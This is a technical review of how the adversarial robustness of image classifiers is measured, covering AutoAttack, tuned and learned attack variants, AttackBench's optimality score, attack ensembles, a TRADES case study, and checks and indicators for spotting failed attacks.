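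The detector caught PGD as reliably as AutoAttack, so the result isn't specific to AutoAttack. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest successful change, which is tiny on an undefended network. On a robust network they would need larger and perhaps more visible changes. Lorenz and colleagues tried smaller values of ε and report that AutoAttack still altered the pictures too much. But none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and a real attacker who knew about it would probably try to. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that 8/255 describes a realistic attack, but it doesn't show that AutoAttack measures robust accuracy incorrectly at that budget.

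*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers behave well in general, repeats this criticism and relies mainly on FGSM and PGD. It also reports results for AutoAttack because so many other papers use it.

Another common complaint about AutoAttack is how much computation it needs. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) calls it inefficient because it needs so many iterations. Scionis and colleagues add that users can't trade accuracy for less computation, or use more computation to get a better result. AutoAttack also doesn't show how far its result is from the lowest that other attacks could reach.

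They estimated that distance by comparing AutoAttack with their own combinations of minimum-norm attacks, which let the user set the amount of computation. On 13 models they had not used to build the combinations, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the usual ℓ∞ perturbation sizes, by 0.2 points on average, even when the combinations were allowed 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ2, AutoAttack was weaker by 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet model at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination of minimum-norm attacks. AutoAttack's settings seem to suit the ℓ∞ tests people use it for most, but to miss more adversarial examples under ℓ2 on ImageNet.

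AutoAttack remains the standard despite these findings. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it in order to focus on network design rather than attack design. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings and variety of attacks, and runs it at several values of ε. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Scionis and colleagues also call it the de facto standard, despite their criticism.

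## Choosing settings for each model by search, learning or combination

AutoAttack uses the same step counts, losses and number of target classes for every model. An evaluator can instead search for settings that suit the model under test, train a network to choose the steps, or divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks that miss different errors. Each approach still requires someone to choose the candidate settings, training models or attacks in advance.

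### Searching for settings on the model under test

HO-FMN (*hyperparameter optimization for fast minimum-norm attacks*) is a version of FMN with interchangeable parts. Mura and colleagues allow these choices:

- the loss, which can be cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR
- the optimizer, which can be plain gradient steps with optional momentum, Adam, or AdaMax, a relative of Adam
- for plain gradient steps, a schedule that either shrinks the step size along a cosine curve or cuts it whenever the loss stops improving

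The four update rules are Adam, AdaMax, and plain steps with either of two schedules. Pairing each rule with each of three losses gives 12 combinations. Each combination also has numerical settings, such as step size (8/255 to 10) and, for plain steps, momentum weight (0 to 0.9). The search runs separately for each combination.

1. Choose eight sets of values spread across the allowed ranges.
2. Run FMN with each set on a batch of 128 images and record the median perturbation size.
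3. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that predicts the median for untried values and the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Try the values with the greatest expected improvement. These may lie close to the best values so far or in a part of the range that the search has barely explored.
5. Refit the model with the new result and repeat until there have been 32 trials.
6. Keep the values that gave the smallest median.

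Mura and colleagues then rank the combinations by their medians and run the best ones on a separate set of 1,000 images.

One FMN run of 200 steps on 128 images took 7.5 seconds, and the 32 trials for one combination took 263 seconds. Fitting the statistical model and choosing values took only 23 of those 263 seconds. At that rate, searching all 12 combinations takes about 53 minutes per model.

### What the search changed

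Mura and colleagues tested 12 robust models from RobustBench under ℓ∞, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The tuned median perturbations ranged from 11.1/255 to 13.2/255 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.2/255 to 4.1/255 on ImageNet. At the customary ε, all 12 models had lower robust accuracy under the top-ranked combination than under untuned FMN, by 1.9 to 3.9 points (2.6 on average). So for at least that share of images, the tuned attack found a perturbation within ε, while the untuned attack found only a larger one.

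The table shows six of the models. APGD ran once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, and the last column gives the lower result.

| Model | Untuned FMN | Top-ranked combination | Lowest of the top three | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 72.4% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| M7, CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| M8, CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| M9, CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 61.0% |
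| M10, ImageNet | 61.9% | 59.7% | not run | 60.8% |
| M12, ImageNet | 61.4% | 58.8% | not run | 59.4% |

Mura and colleagues count HO-FMN as stronger than APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, using the lowest result from three tuned combinations. The top-ranked combination alone beats APGD on four, ties on one and loses on four. On ImageNet, where they ran only that combination, it beats APGD on all three models.

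The ranking is not very reliable. On M1, the medians of the top three combinations differ by less than 1%, and the one ranked first was the weakest of the three on the test images. The combination ranked first was the strongest or tied for strongest on five of the nine CIFAR-10 models. One reason may be that the search minimizes the median, which on these models is well above the 8/255 used for the comparison. The best settings for finding perturbations near 12/255 may not be the best for images that fail at 8/255.

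The search accounts for only part of the gain over untuned FMN. HO-FMN also replaces FMN's gradient scaling with a sign step under ℓ∞. The untuned attack used a step size of 1, below the range of 10 to 1,000 that Pintor and colleagues had tried for this norm, so it may have been a weak baseline.

The best settings varied between models, so one preset doesn't suit them all. Plain steps with the cosine schedule and the DLR loss came first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models. This combination is FMN's original optimizer and schedule with a different loss. Its best step size still varied from 0.053 to 0.299 across those six models. On ImageNet, the margin loss came first on two of the three models.

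The search ranges are also preset. For three of the 12 models, the search chose a step size at one end of the allowed range. For M12, it chose the largest allowed step size, momentum and dampening (a setting that reduces the weight of each new gradient). Better values may therefore lie outside the ranges. The evaluator still sets the number of steps and the initial rate at which FMN changes the perturbation size (0.05).

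Tuning saves time only if the evaluator tests enough images. On M9, a tuned HO-FMN run on 128 images took about 5 seconds and gave a median of 0.053. APGD needed a search over ε and took 15 to 16 seconds to reach 0.054, a difference smaller than the resolution of that search. HO-FMN thus saves the time of about two runs per batch, but tuning all 12 combinations takes 384 runs. If every run takes equally long, the time saved makes up for the tuning after about 190 batches, or 25,000 images, more than twice the CIFAR-10 test set. Tuning only the combination that usually performs best lowers this to about 2,000 images.

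### Training a network to choose each step

HO-FMN chooses among existing update rules. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, instead train a network to produce the update. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it receives the gradient and its memory h, and returns a direction g and a new memory:

[gₜ, hₜ₊₁] = m( ∇L(xₜ, y), hₜ ),

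xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α·gₜ ).

The network m has only two layers of 20 units. It handles each pixel value separately, with the same weights but a separate memory for each. Its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so it can move a value by less than α, which a sign step can't do.

To train it, Yang and colleagues run 20-step attacks and adjust the network's weights to maximize

Σₜ [ wₜ·L(xₜ, y) − λₜ·‖gₜ − sign ∇L(xₜ, y)‖₂² ],

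averaged over training images and models. The first term rewards a high loss. They set every wₜ to 1, so a high loss counts at every step and not just at the end.

The second term keeps the network close to PGD, whose direction is the sign of the gradient. With their value of λₜ = 0.1, an output of 0.5 where PGD would use 1 adds a penalty of 0.025, and a full step in the opposite direction adds 0.4. In statistical terms, this is a *prior* under which the best direction is normally distributed around PGD's, with a variance of 1/(2λ), or 5. This variance is large for outputs between −1 and 1, so the network can still depart from PGD. Without this term, training was slower and produced a weaker attack. Raising λ tended to speed up training but made little difference to the final result.

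Projection also makes training harder. When it pulls a pixel value back to the limit, a slight change in the network's output no longer affects that pixel, so the training gradient there is zero. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the training gradients as if projection left every value unchanged.

They first trained a separate network for each of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and compared it with hand-designed update rules. Every attack used the margin loss, ε = 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. The Nesterov column refers to a form of momentum that computes the gradient a little further along the accumulated direction. The robust accuracies were:

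| Model | Gradient descent (PGD) | Momentum (MI-FGSM) | Nesterov | Adam | Learned update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 58.73% | 59.27% | 59.61% | 58.69% | 58.57% |
| Pre-training | 56.77% | 57.12% | 57.20% | 56.77% | 56.63% |
| Overfitting | 54.27% | 54.67% | 54.85% | 54.30% | 54.13% |
| FastAT | 46.69% | 47.33% | 47.30% | 46.69% | 46.54% |

The learned update is the strongest on every model, beating the best hand-designed rule by 0.12 to 0.15 percentage points, or 12 to 15 images in a test set of 10,000. The difference is small but probably not due to chance, because repeated training runs differed by only about 0.01 points.

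In an ℓ2 test on two models, the learned update again beat plain gradient steps by about 0.2 points, while Adam did about 8 points worse than plain steps. All the attacks used the same step size, which may not have suited Adam. A hand-designed rule that works well under one norm can therefore perform badly under another, and the evaluator might not notice without running a second attack for comparison.

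### Transfer to models outside the training set

Training a new network for every defence takes time, so Yang and colleagues also train one network on several defences and use it on other defences. This is the model-agnostic attack in their paper's title, abbreviated as MAMA.

1. Choose three of four training defences at random and set the fourth aside.
2. Make a trial update to the network's weights, using the three.
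3. Measure how well the trial weights attack the fourth.
4. Update the original weights so that both results improve.

This training method rewards changes that help on a defence the trial update didn't use. In the published comparison, the network trained this way did slightly better (by 0.04 to 0.07 points) on four unseen defences than one trained on all four training defences at once.

At 20 steps, however, MAMA seems to have little advantage over PGD. On the FastAT model, MAMA left a robust accuracy of 46.68% or 46.69%, depending on its training set, while plain PGD left 46.69%. On the Pre-training model, the figures were 56.74% and 56.77%. Yang and colleagues report these results in separate experiments and don't compare them directly, but the step count and step size were the same.

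MAMA did better in a larger test of 12 CIFAR-10 models, where it used 100 steps, 20 restarts and *output diversified initialization* (ODI). ODI begins each restart by moving the image in a direction that changes a random mixture of the model's logits. Robust accuracy was on average 0.12 points lower with the learned update than with ODI alone. The reduction was the same for the eight models not used to train MAMA as for the four that were.

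MAMA with ODI also beat AutoAttack on all 12 models, by 0.10 points on average, and used 2,000 forward passes per image where AutoAttack used 7,400. Most of its strength comes from the starting points ODI chooses. Replacing ordinary random restarts with ODI lowered the robustness estimate from PGD with the margin loss by 1.3 points on average, about eleven times the gain from learning the update.

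The same network transferred to other datasets without further training. On three CIFAR-100 models and two ImageNet models, it matched AutoAttack or beat it by up to 0.05 points.

Learning the update rule removes the choice between gradient descent, momentum and similar rules. The evaluator still sets ε, the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. The length of the attacks used in training is also preset, but this is a mild constraint, since networks trained on 20-step attacks still outperformed the hand-designed rules in attacks of up to 100 steps.

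The choice of loss still matters much more than the learned update. On the HYDRA model, switching from PGD with cross-entropy to MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy from 60.38% to 57.63%. Adding the learned update to either attack lowered it by about 0.1 points.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Gains this small are hard to judge when attacks use different amounts of computation. AttackBench therefore limits every attack to 2,000 queries per image. Cinà and colleagues used it to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, almost all with their default settings.

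The benchmark counts queries with a wrapper around the model, so the attack's code doesn't have to change. After 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, which stops the attack from making further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation so far, because some implementations return only their last attempt, which may be worse than an earlier one.

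Minimum-norm attacks return a distance for each image, so the benchmark can score them directly. Fixed-budget attacks need a search over ε. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255, doubles ε after each failure and halves it after each success. Once it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, it repeatedly tests the midpoint. Suppose an attack needs ε of at least 5.3/255 to succeed on an image. In units of 1/255, it fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. The six remaining trials test 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, and the search returns 5.3125/255.

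The ten trials share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 100 ordinary gradient steps, while a minimum-norm attack can take 1,000 steps in a single run. Even so, the targeted version of APGD ranked first under ℓ∞ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is good evidence that a fixed-budget attack can produce a whole robustness-perturbation curve without an enormous number of queries.

### Scoring an attack against the best known result

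To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first take the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. These distances form the best-known curve. The *optimality* of an attack is then

(ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unperturbed images, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the best-known curve reaches zero. A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known curve from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best-known distance on every image scores 1 (100%), and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0.

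Take four images that the model classifies correctly. The best-known distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and attack P finds 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The curves are:

| ε | Best known | Attack P |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| from 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 75% | 75% |
| from 0.4 to just under 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| from 0.5 to just under 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| from 0.6 to just under 0.8 | 25% | 25% |
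| from 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0% | 25% |

Up to ε₀ = 0.8, the area is 0.5 under the best-known curve and 0.525 under P's. P's optimality is therefore

(0.8 − 0.525) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 91.7%.

P loses all of those 8.3 points on the second image. Its error on the fourth doesn't affect its score, and neither would failing on that image altogether, because the areas are computed only up to 0.8.

One very robust image can also make large errors on other images look small. If the fourth image's best-known distance were 8 instead of 0.8, and P still made the same error on the second image, P's score would be 99.6%. An attack can therefore score above 99% and still be inaccurate at the perturbation sizes an evaluator cares about.

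The score also depends on which other attacks are in the benchmark. Suppose a new attack finds a perturbation of 0.3 for the fourth image. The best-known curve now reaches zero at 0.6, and P's score falls from 91.7% to 55.6%, although P has not changed. Before the new attack was added, readers could not have told from the scores that every attack in the benchmark had missed this perturbation.

### Different versions of the same attack

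Evaluators usually take an attack from a software library and assume that it behaves like the original. AttackBench found large differences between versions of APGD:

| Test | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version | Difference in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART library, 26% | One starting point or five |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% | DLR or cross-entropy |
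| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib library, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% | DLR or cross-entropy |

In the first row, the extra starting points use up the queries before the search can try smaller values of ε. The same default might be harmless in an ordinary test at one ε with no query limit. The 90.9% comes from a variant of APGD designed for ℓ1, so the number of starting points may not be the only difference.

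The loss may not fully explain the two ImageNet gaps either. On CIFAR-10, the original code and AdvLib gave similar results under both norms. In Croce and Hein's tests, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered APGD's average robust accuracy by only 5.5 points. Optimality is a different measure from robust accuracy, but a gap of nearly 60 points suggests another cause.

Other differences affect the amount of computation. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one, so they can take fewer steps within a fixed number of queries. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that stopped attacks altogether, including one in a version of FMN for ℓ0.

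These results mean that a reader of an evaluation that used "APGD with default settings" also needs to know which library supplied the attack. Two libraries can have different default losses or numbers of restarts for APGD.

### Building a combination of attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality, so different attacks must have found the best perturbations for different images. Scionis and colleagues use this to combine attacks for a chosen query budget. Several of them also worked on HO-FMN or AttackBench, so the three projects aren't independent.

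The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and APGDmin, a new version of APGD that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and then adjusts the perturbation size much as FMN does. It also includes runs aimed at each of nine wrong classes and, for most attacks, five restarts.

They ran everything on 17 training models, with up to 1,000 queries per run, and recorded the best distance after every ten queries. A *greedy* procedure, which always takes the best immediate step, then built the combination from these records.

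1. Start with no queries assigned to any run.
2. Consider every way to start a run or extend an existing one, in units of 100 queries.
3. For each, look up how much the combination's average optimality would rise, and divide the gain by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the highest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the query budget runs out or nothing improves the score.

The procedure can select a weak attack over a strong one. In the four-image example, an attack that finds 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 has an optimality of 42% by itself. But it finds the best-known perturbations for the second and fourth images, so adding it to P raises the combined score from 91.7% to 100%. Adding a second attack with the same distances as P would leave the score at 91.7%.

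This may explain why none of the ℓ2 combinations includes DDN, although it ranked first under ℓ2 in AttackBench. The smallest ℓ2 combination divides its 4,000 queries among ALMA, PDGD and two versions of APGDmin. ALMA and PDGD adjust the weight of a misclassification penalty during the run. Under ℓ∞, the smallest combination uses FMN and APGDmin. Most of its queries go to APGDmin with the DLR loss.

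Scionis and colleagues saved the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run if the result is inconclusive.

### Results on 13 held-out models

The main test used 13 robust models that had played no part in building the combinations, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. AutoAttack's optimality comes from its approximate curve, built from runs at ten values of ε. The table gives the average optimality for each norm and the number of models on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack:

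| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination, 4,000 queries | Combination, 12,000 queries | Matched or beat AutoAttack at 4,000 | At 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The case for the combinations is strongest under ℓ2. With 4,000 queries, the combination already did as well as AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 models. At the customary ε, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, even though AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per image on these models for a single value of ε.

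Under ℓ∞, the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on ten models when measured over the whole curve, but on only five at the customary ε. The procedure that chose the combination optimized the whole curve, while AutoAttack searches at exactly the ε being tested. At 8/255, the combination was stronger than AutoAttack on one of the eight CIFAR-10 models, tied on four and weaker on three. At 4/255, it was weaker on all five ImageNet models, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. An evaluator who wants a RobustBench-style figure would therefore probably do slightly better with AutoAttack on an ImageNet model, while on CIFAR-10 the two are about equally strong.

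The ℓ∞ averages also differ by less than half a point, so how AutoAttack's curve was approximated could matter. Joining points with straight lines overestimates the area where the curve is convex and underestimates it where the curve is concave. Either error could change the count on models whose two scores are nearly equal.

Using a fixed number of queries also has disadvantages. On one weak ImageNet model, AutoAttack needed only 372 queries per image at the customary ℓ2 size. The smallest combination uses 4,000 on every model, though it returns a whole curve. These figures leave out the runs on the training models. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the query budget doesn't limit those runs, although people who use the finished combinations don't have to repeat them.

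### Models unlike those used for tuning

The combinations scored almost as well on the held-out models as on the training models, with average differences below 0.4 points. However, nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or code release as at least one training model. The test therefore shows that the settings work on new models similar to the training models, but it gives much less information about defences that work in a new way.

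Yang and colleagues also tested MAMA only on adversarially trained models, which they chose because these were the most robust. The eight "unseen" CIFAR-10 models used different training methods from the four models in MAMA's training set, but four of the eight shared an architecture with a model in that set, and all 12 relied on some form of adversarial training.

The two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 200 shows how a learned update can fail. With cross-entropy, both gradient entries are stored as zero. MAMA's network uses the same weights for every pixel value, so if it starts at the original image with equal memories, it must change both values by the same amount. At ε = 0.3, raising both by 0.3 closes only half of the logit gap, so the attack fails although an adversarial example exists. Training cannot change this, because the network receives the same input for both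 pixels.

HO-FMN would handle this case better because it searches on the model itself. Its runs with the margin loss would quickly find the error that its cross-entropy runs would miss, so the search would choose the margin loss. But it can't help when every loss on its list gives useless gradients. It would still return the best of its 12 combinations, and the ranking wouldn't show that all of them had failed.

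The pools of AttackBench and "Adversarial Frontiers" share this weakness because they contain only attacks that use gradients. One of AttackBench's CIFAR-10 models has a defence that obscures its gradients. On such a model, a score of 100% means only that no other gradient attack in the pool did better. Scionis and colleagues warn that their combinations don't faithfully evaluate such defences. AutoAttack has some protection because it includes Square Attack, as results on the Xiao network showed.

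Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks to the pool. Their procedure needs only a distance for each image, so it could combine such attacks with the existing ones. But the evaluator would first have to decide how to compare how much computation the attacks use, since a gradient-free attack makes no backward passes.

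## Checking whether a robustness figure reflects the model or the settings

Several groups have attacked one published network at the same ε, and their results show how far a robustness figure can move when only the attack changes. The network comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. This method trains a network to label clean pictures correctly and to keep its output nearly the same when an attack perturbs them. The TRADES network for CIFAR-10 labels 84.92% of unchanged test pictures correctly. Under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, the results are:

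| Attack | Steps and restarts | Gradient steps per picture, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 20 steps | 20 | 56.61% |
| Repeated FGSM | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 56.43% |
| Tuned PGD | 50 steps, 20 restarts | 1,000 | 54.05% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 180,000 | 53.70% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 steps, 20 restarts for each of 9 classes | 180,000 | 53.07% |
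| AutoAttack | Four attacks | 1,900, plus 5,000 queries without gradients | 53.08% |

The FGSM figures come from the TRADES paper, the PGD and MultiTargeted figures from Gowal and colleagues, and the AutoAttack figure from Croce and Hein. "Repeated FGSM" is PGD with sign steps and a fixed step size. For the 1,000-step version, Gowal and colleagues quote 56.53% from the TRADES leaderboard instead of the 56.43% in the TRADES paper, a difference of ten images in 10,000.

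### What lowered the figure

The 1,000-step FGSM attack and the smaller PGD attack appear to have computed the same number of gradients, since 50 × 20 is also 1,000. This assumes that the FGSM attack ran only once. The TRADES paper mentions no restarts, and *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which repeats the TRADES test settings, lists a step size of 0.003 and no random start. Every run would then start from the original image and follow the same path, so restarts would have been pointless.

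Tuned PGD still lowered the robustness figure by 2.4 points when given equal computation. Gowal and colleagues chose the optimizer, step size and loss by grid search, and replaced one long run with 20 short ones from random points. They made all these changes at once, so the two figures don't show which change mattered most.

Within AutoAttack, APGD with cross-entropy leaves 55.28% accuracy after 100 steps, 1.15 points less than FGSM leaves after 1,000. Switching to the DLR loss with five restarts lowers the figure to 54.04%, and targeting each of the nine wrong classes lowers it to 53.10%. The total number of steps also rises, from 100 to 500 to 900, but extra steps made little difference for FGSM, where going from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points.

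Extra computation also did little for tuned PGD. Using 180 times as many gradients lowered its robustness figure by 0.35 points, while MultiTargeted lowered it by another 0.63 points with no extra computation. AutoAttack came within one image of MultiTargeted's result with about 1% as many gradient steps.

The TRADES paper also reports weaker attacks on the same network at the same ε. MI-FGSM left accuracy at 57.95%, DeepFool at 61.38% and Carlini-Wagner at 81.24%. An evaluator who had run only Carlini-Wagner would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

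### Seven checks and the faults they expose

An evaluator with only one figure can still look for signs that the attack is failing. Several of the checks below come from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. The first ones involve rerunning the attack the evaluator already has, and the last may take weeks.

1. **Raise the number of steps, then the number of restarts, until the figure settles.** If it keeps falling, the search was unfinished. Ten or 20 steps are often too few for a robust network.
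2. **Raise ε until robust accuracy reaches zero.** At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, where every picture can become the same grey square, the true figure on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%, because its ten classes are equally common. At a limit of 1, any picture can become any other. An attack that still fails there is missing errors that certainly exist. The steps have to grow with ε, however. Twenty steps of 0.003 can't move a pixel value by more than 0.06, so they could fail this check on a sound network.
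3. **Change the loss.** A large drop shows that the first loss was a poor guide to errors on this model.
4. **Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000.** The labels stay the same, so if the measured figure moves, the scale of the logits was misleading the attack. The check needs a loss such as cross-entropy, because DLR ignores the scale.
5. **Confirm that the attack keeps its best picture.** A run can cross into an error at step 30 and be back on the correct side by step 50. If the software returns only the last picture, the evaluator counts a success as a failure.
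6. **Run an attack that uses no gradients.** It should normally do worse than one that does. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. On the TRADES network, Square Attack leaves 59.43%, well above the 53.10% of targeted APGD, so there is no warning. On the Xiao network described earlier, Square Attack was the stronger of the two by almost 12 points.
7. **Write an attack for this particular defence.** This can expose a component that every standard attack handles badly.

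An easier version of the second check needs no extreme values. True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, so if measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger ε missed errors it found at the smaller one.

### Why a settled figure can still be wrong

The TRADES network would have passed the first check at the wrong value. Running fifty times as many FGSM steps changed its robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the figure had settled at about 56.4%. Later attacks showed that it was at least 3.4 points too high. The extra steps refined the search for a high cross-entropy near one starting point, but that search missed errors that the later attacks found on several hundred pictures.

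Adding restarts can produce the same kind of plateau. If only one random start in 1,000 leads to a picture's adversarial example, 20 restarts find it 2% of the time and 180 find it 16% of the time. With a few hundred such pictures in the test set, the curve of robust accuracy against restarts looks nearly flat while most of their adversarial examples remain undiscovered. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this is why further restarts barely helped PGD on their CIFAR-10 networks. On those networks, MultiTargeted with one restart for each class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds.

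In the worst case the gradient is zero everywhere, the picture never moves, and the figure settles at once.

Agreement between attacks that search in different ways is better evidence than a flat curve from one attack. On the TRADES network, MultiTargeted and AutoAttack differ by 0.01 percentage points, and robust accuracy is 53.05% when an input counts as an error if any of three attacks run by Gowal and colleagues succeeds on it. But MultiTargeted and AutoAttack both get much of their strength from targeting one wrong class at a time, so they may miss some of the same errors. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, gives a robust accuracy of 53.45%. This is reassuring because FAB searches differently, although it also depends on the network's gradients.

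### Six indicators that a program can compute

A person has to decide when to run these checks and how to interpret the results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns several of them into measurements that software can compute for each image.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Replace the faulty component's gradient with an approximation |
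| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the picture | Average the loss over many such points, or over the defence's own random choices |
| Silent success | The last picture has the right label, but an earlier one in the run had a wrong label | Return the best picture |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
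| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the substitute model that the attack used, but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack finds no error even without a limit on ε | Change the loss |

When a component has no useful gradient, the usual approximation is to run it as normal on the forward pass and treat it as if it changed nothing on the backward pass. This suits JPEG compression, for example, because its rounding step has no useful gradient but the compressed picture is close to the original.

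To detect unstable predictions, the program compares the loss L₀ at the picture with the losses Lᵢ at s = 100 random points within 0.001 of it:

V = min( (1/s) · Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀| , 1 ).

The warning threshold is V = 0.1. Networks with noisy gradients scored above 0.4 and the others scored about 0.03 or less, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated them.

For incomplete optimization, let B_k be the best loss found by step k of an n-step run. The program computes

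D = |B_n − B_{n−10}| / (highest B − lowest B),

with a threshold of 0.01. Pintor and colleagues write attacks as minimizing a loss, so "best" here means lowest. If the best loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 over the run and stood at 0.53 ten steps before the end, D is 0.03/1.5, or 2%, and the evaluator should continue. A ten-step attack that makes any progress always has D = 100%, because the last ten steps are the whole run.

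Before the attack begins, the program tests ten random images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either would make an attack on the full test set useless. After the attack has run, it checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these problems explains why, the program attacks ten images without a limit on ε.

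Pintor and colleagues found silent success in widely used software. The PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. They name the versions they examined, such as Foolbox 3.3.3 and ART 1.11.0, so an evaluator can check whether an old result came from one of them. AutoAttack has a related fault when used for transfer attacks. If it can't fool the source model, it returns the original image, so the target model isn't tested on a perturbed one.

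### Results on 18 models

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to 15 image classifiers, two malware detectors and one network that recognizes spoken keywords. Among the image classifiers were seven defences with faulty evaluations. They repeated each original attack on 100 test pictures, then applied the remedies. They also ran APGD without the remedies, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR:

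| Defence | Warnings for the original attack | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
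| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

With 100 pictures, these figures can easily be off by several points, but most of the drops are far larger. No indicator gave a warning on two networks with sound evaluations, one undefended (0% robust accuracy) and one adversarially trained (48%).

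The distillation result shows why one convergence test isn't enough. That network's probabilities are so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient is zero. The loss never changed, so D was zero, and by that measure the attack had converged at a robust accuracy of 95%. The gradient test and the attack without a limit both revealed the failure. Using the logits directly then reduced robust accuracy to 1%.

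Running APGD with both losses and taking the lower result would have been enough for four of the seven defences. The better version of APGD still left robust accuracy at 12%, 28% and 51% on the other three, the defences with random transformations, a very jagged loss and a compression step with no gradient. A better step size can't fix these problems. For the jagged network, Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around the image, and even then two of the indicators still gave warnings on some images.

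The indicators also gave warnings on six other published robust models. Without a limit on ε, both versions of APGD failed on all ten pictures for one of these models, and on two to five for the others. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

That seems too strong for some of the six networks, because a search can get stuck far from the original picture and still work well within 8/255 of it. One of them, an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues, had already been tested with AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD and 60.12% under FAB, so two different kinds of gradient search gave similar results, and Square Attack was less effective than both. The warning may also depend on the attack, because the adversarially trained network with the sound evaluation passed the same check under ordinary PGD. The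 warning is much harder to dismiss for the model with a measured robust accuracy of 90%, where the attack failed on all ten pictures.

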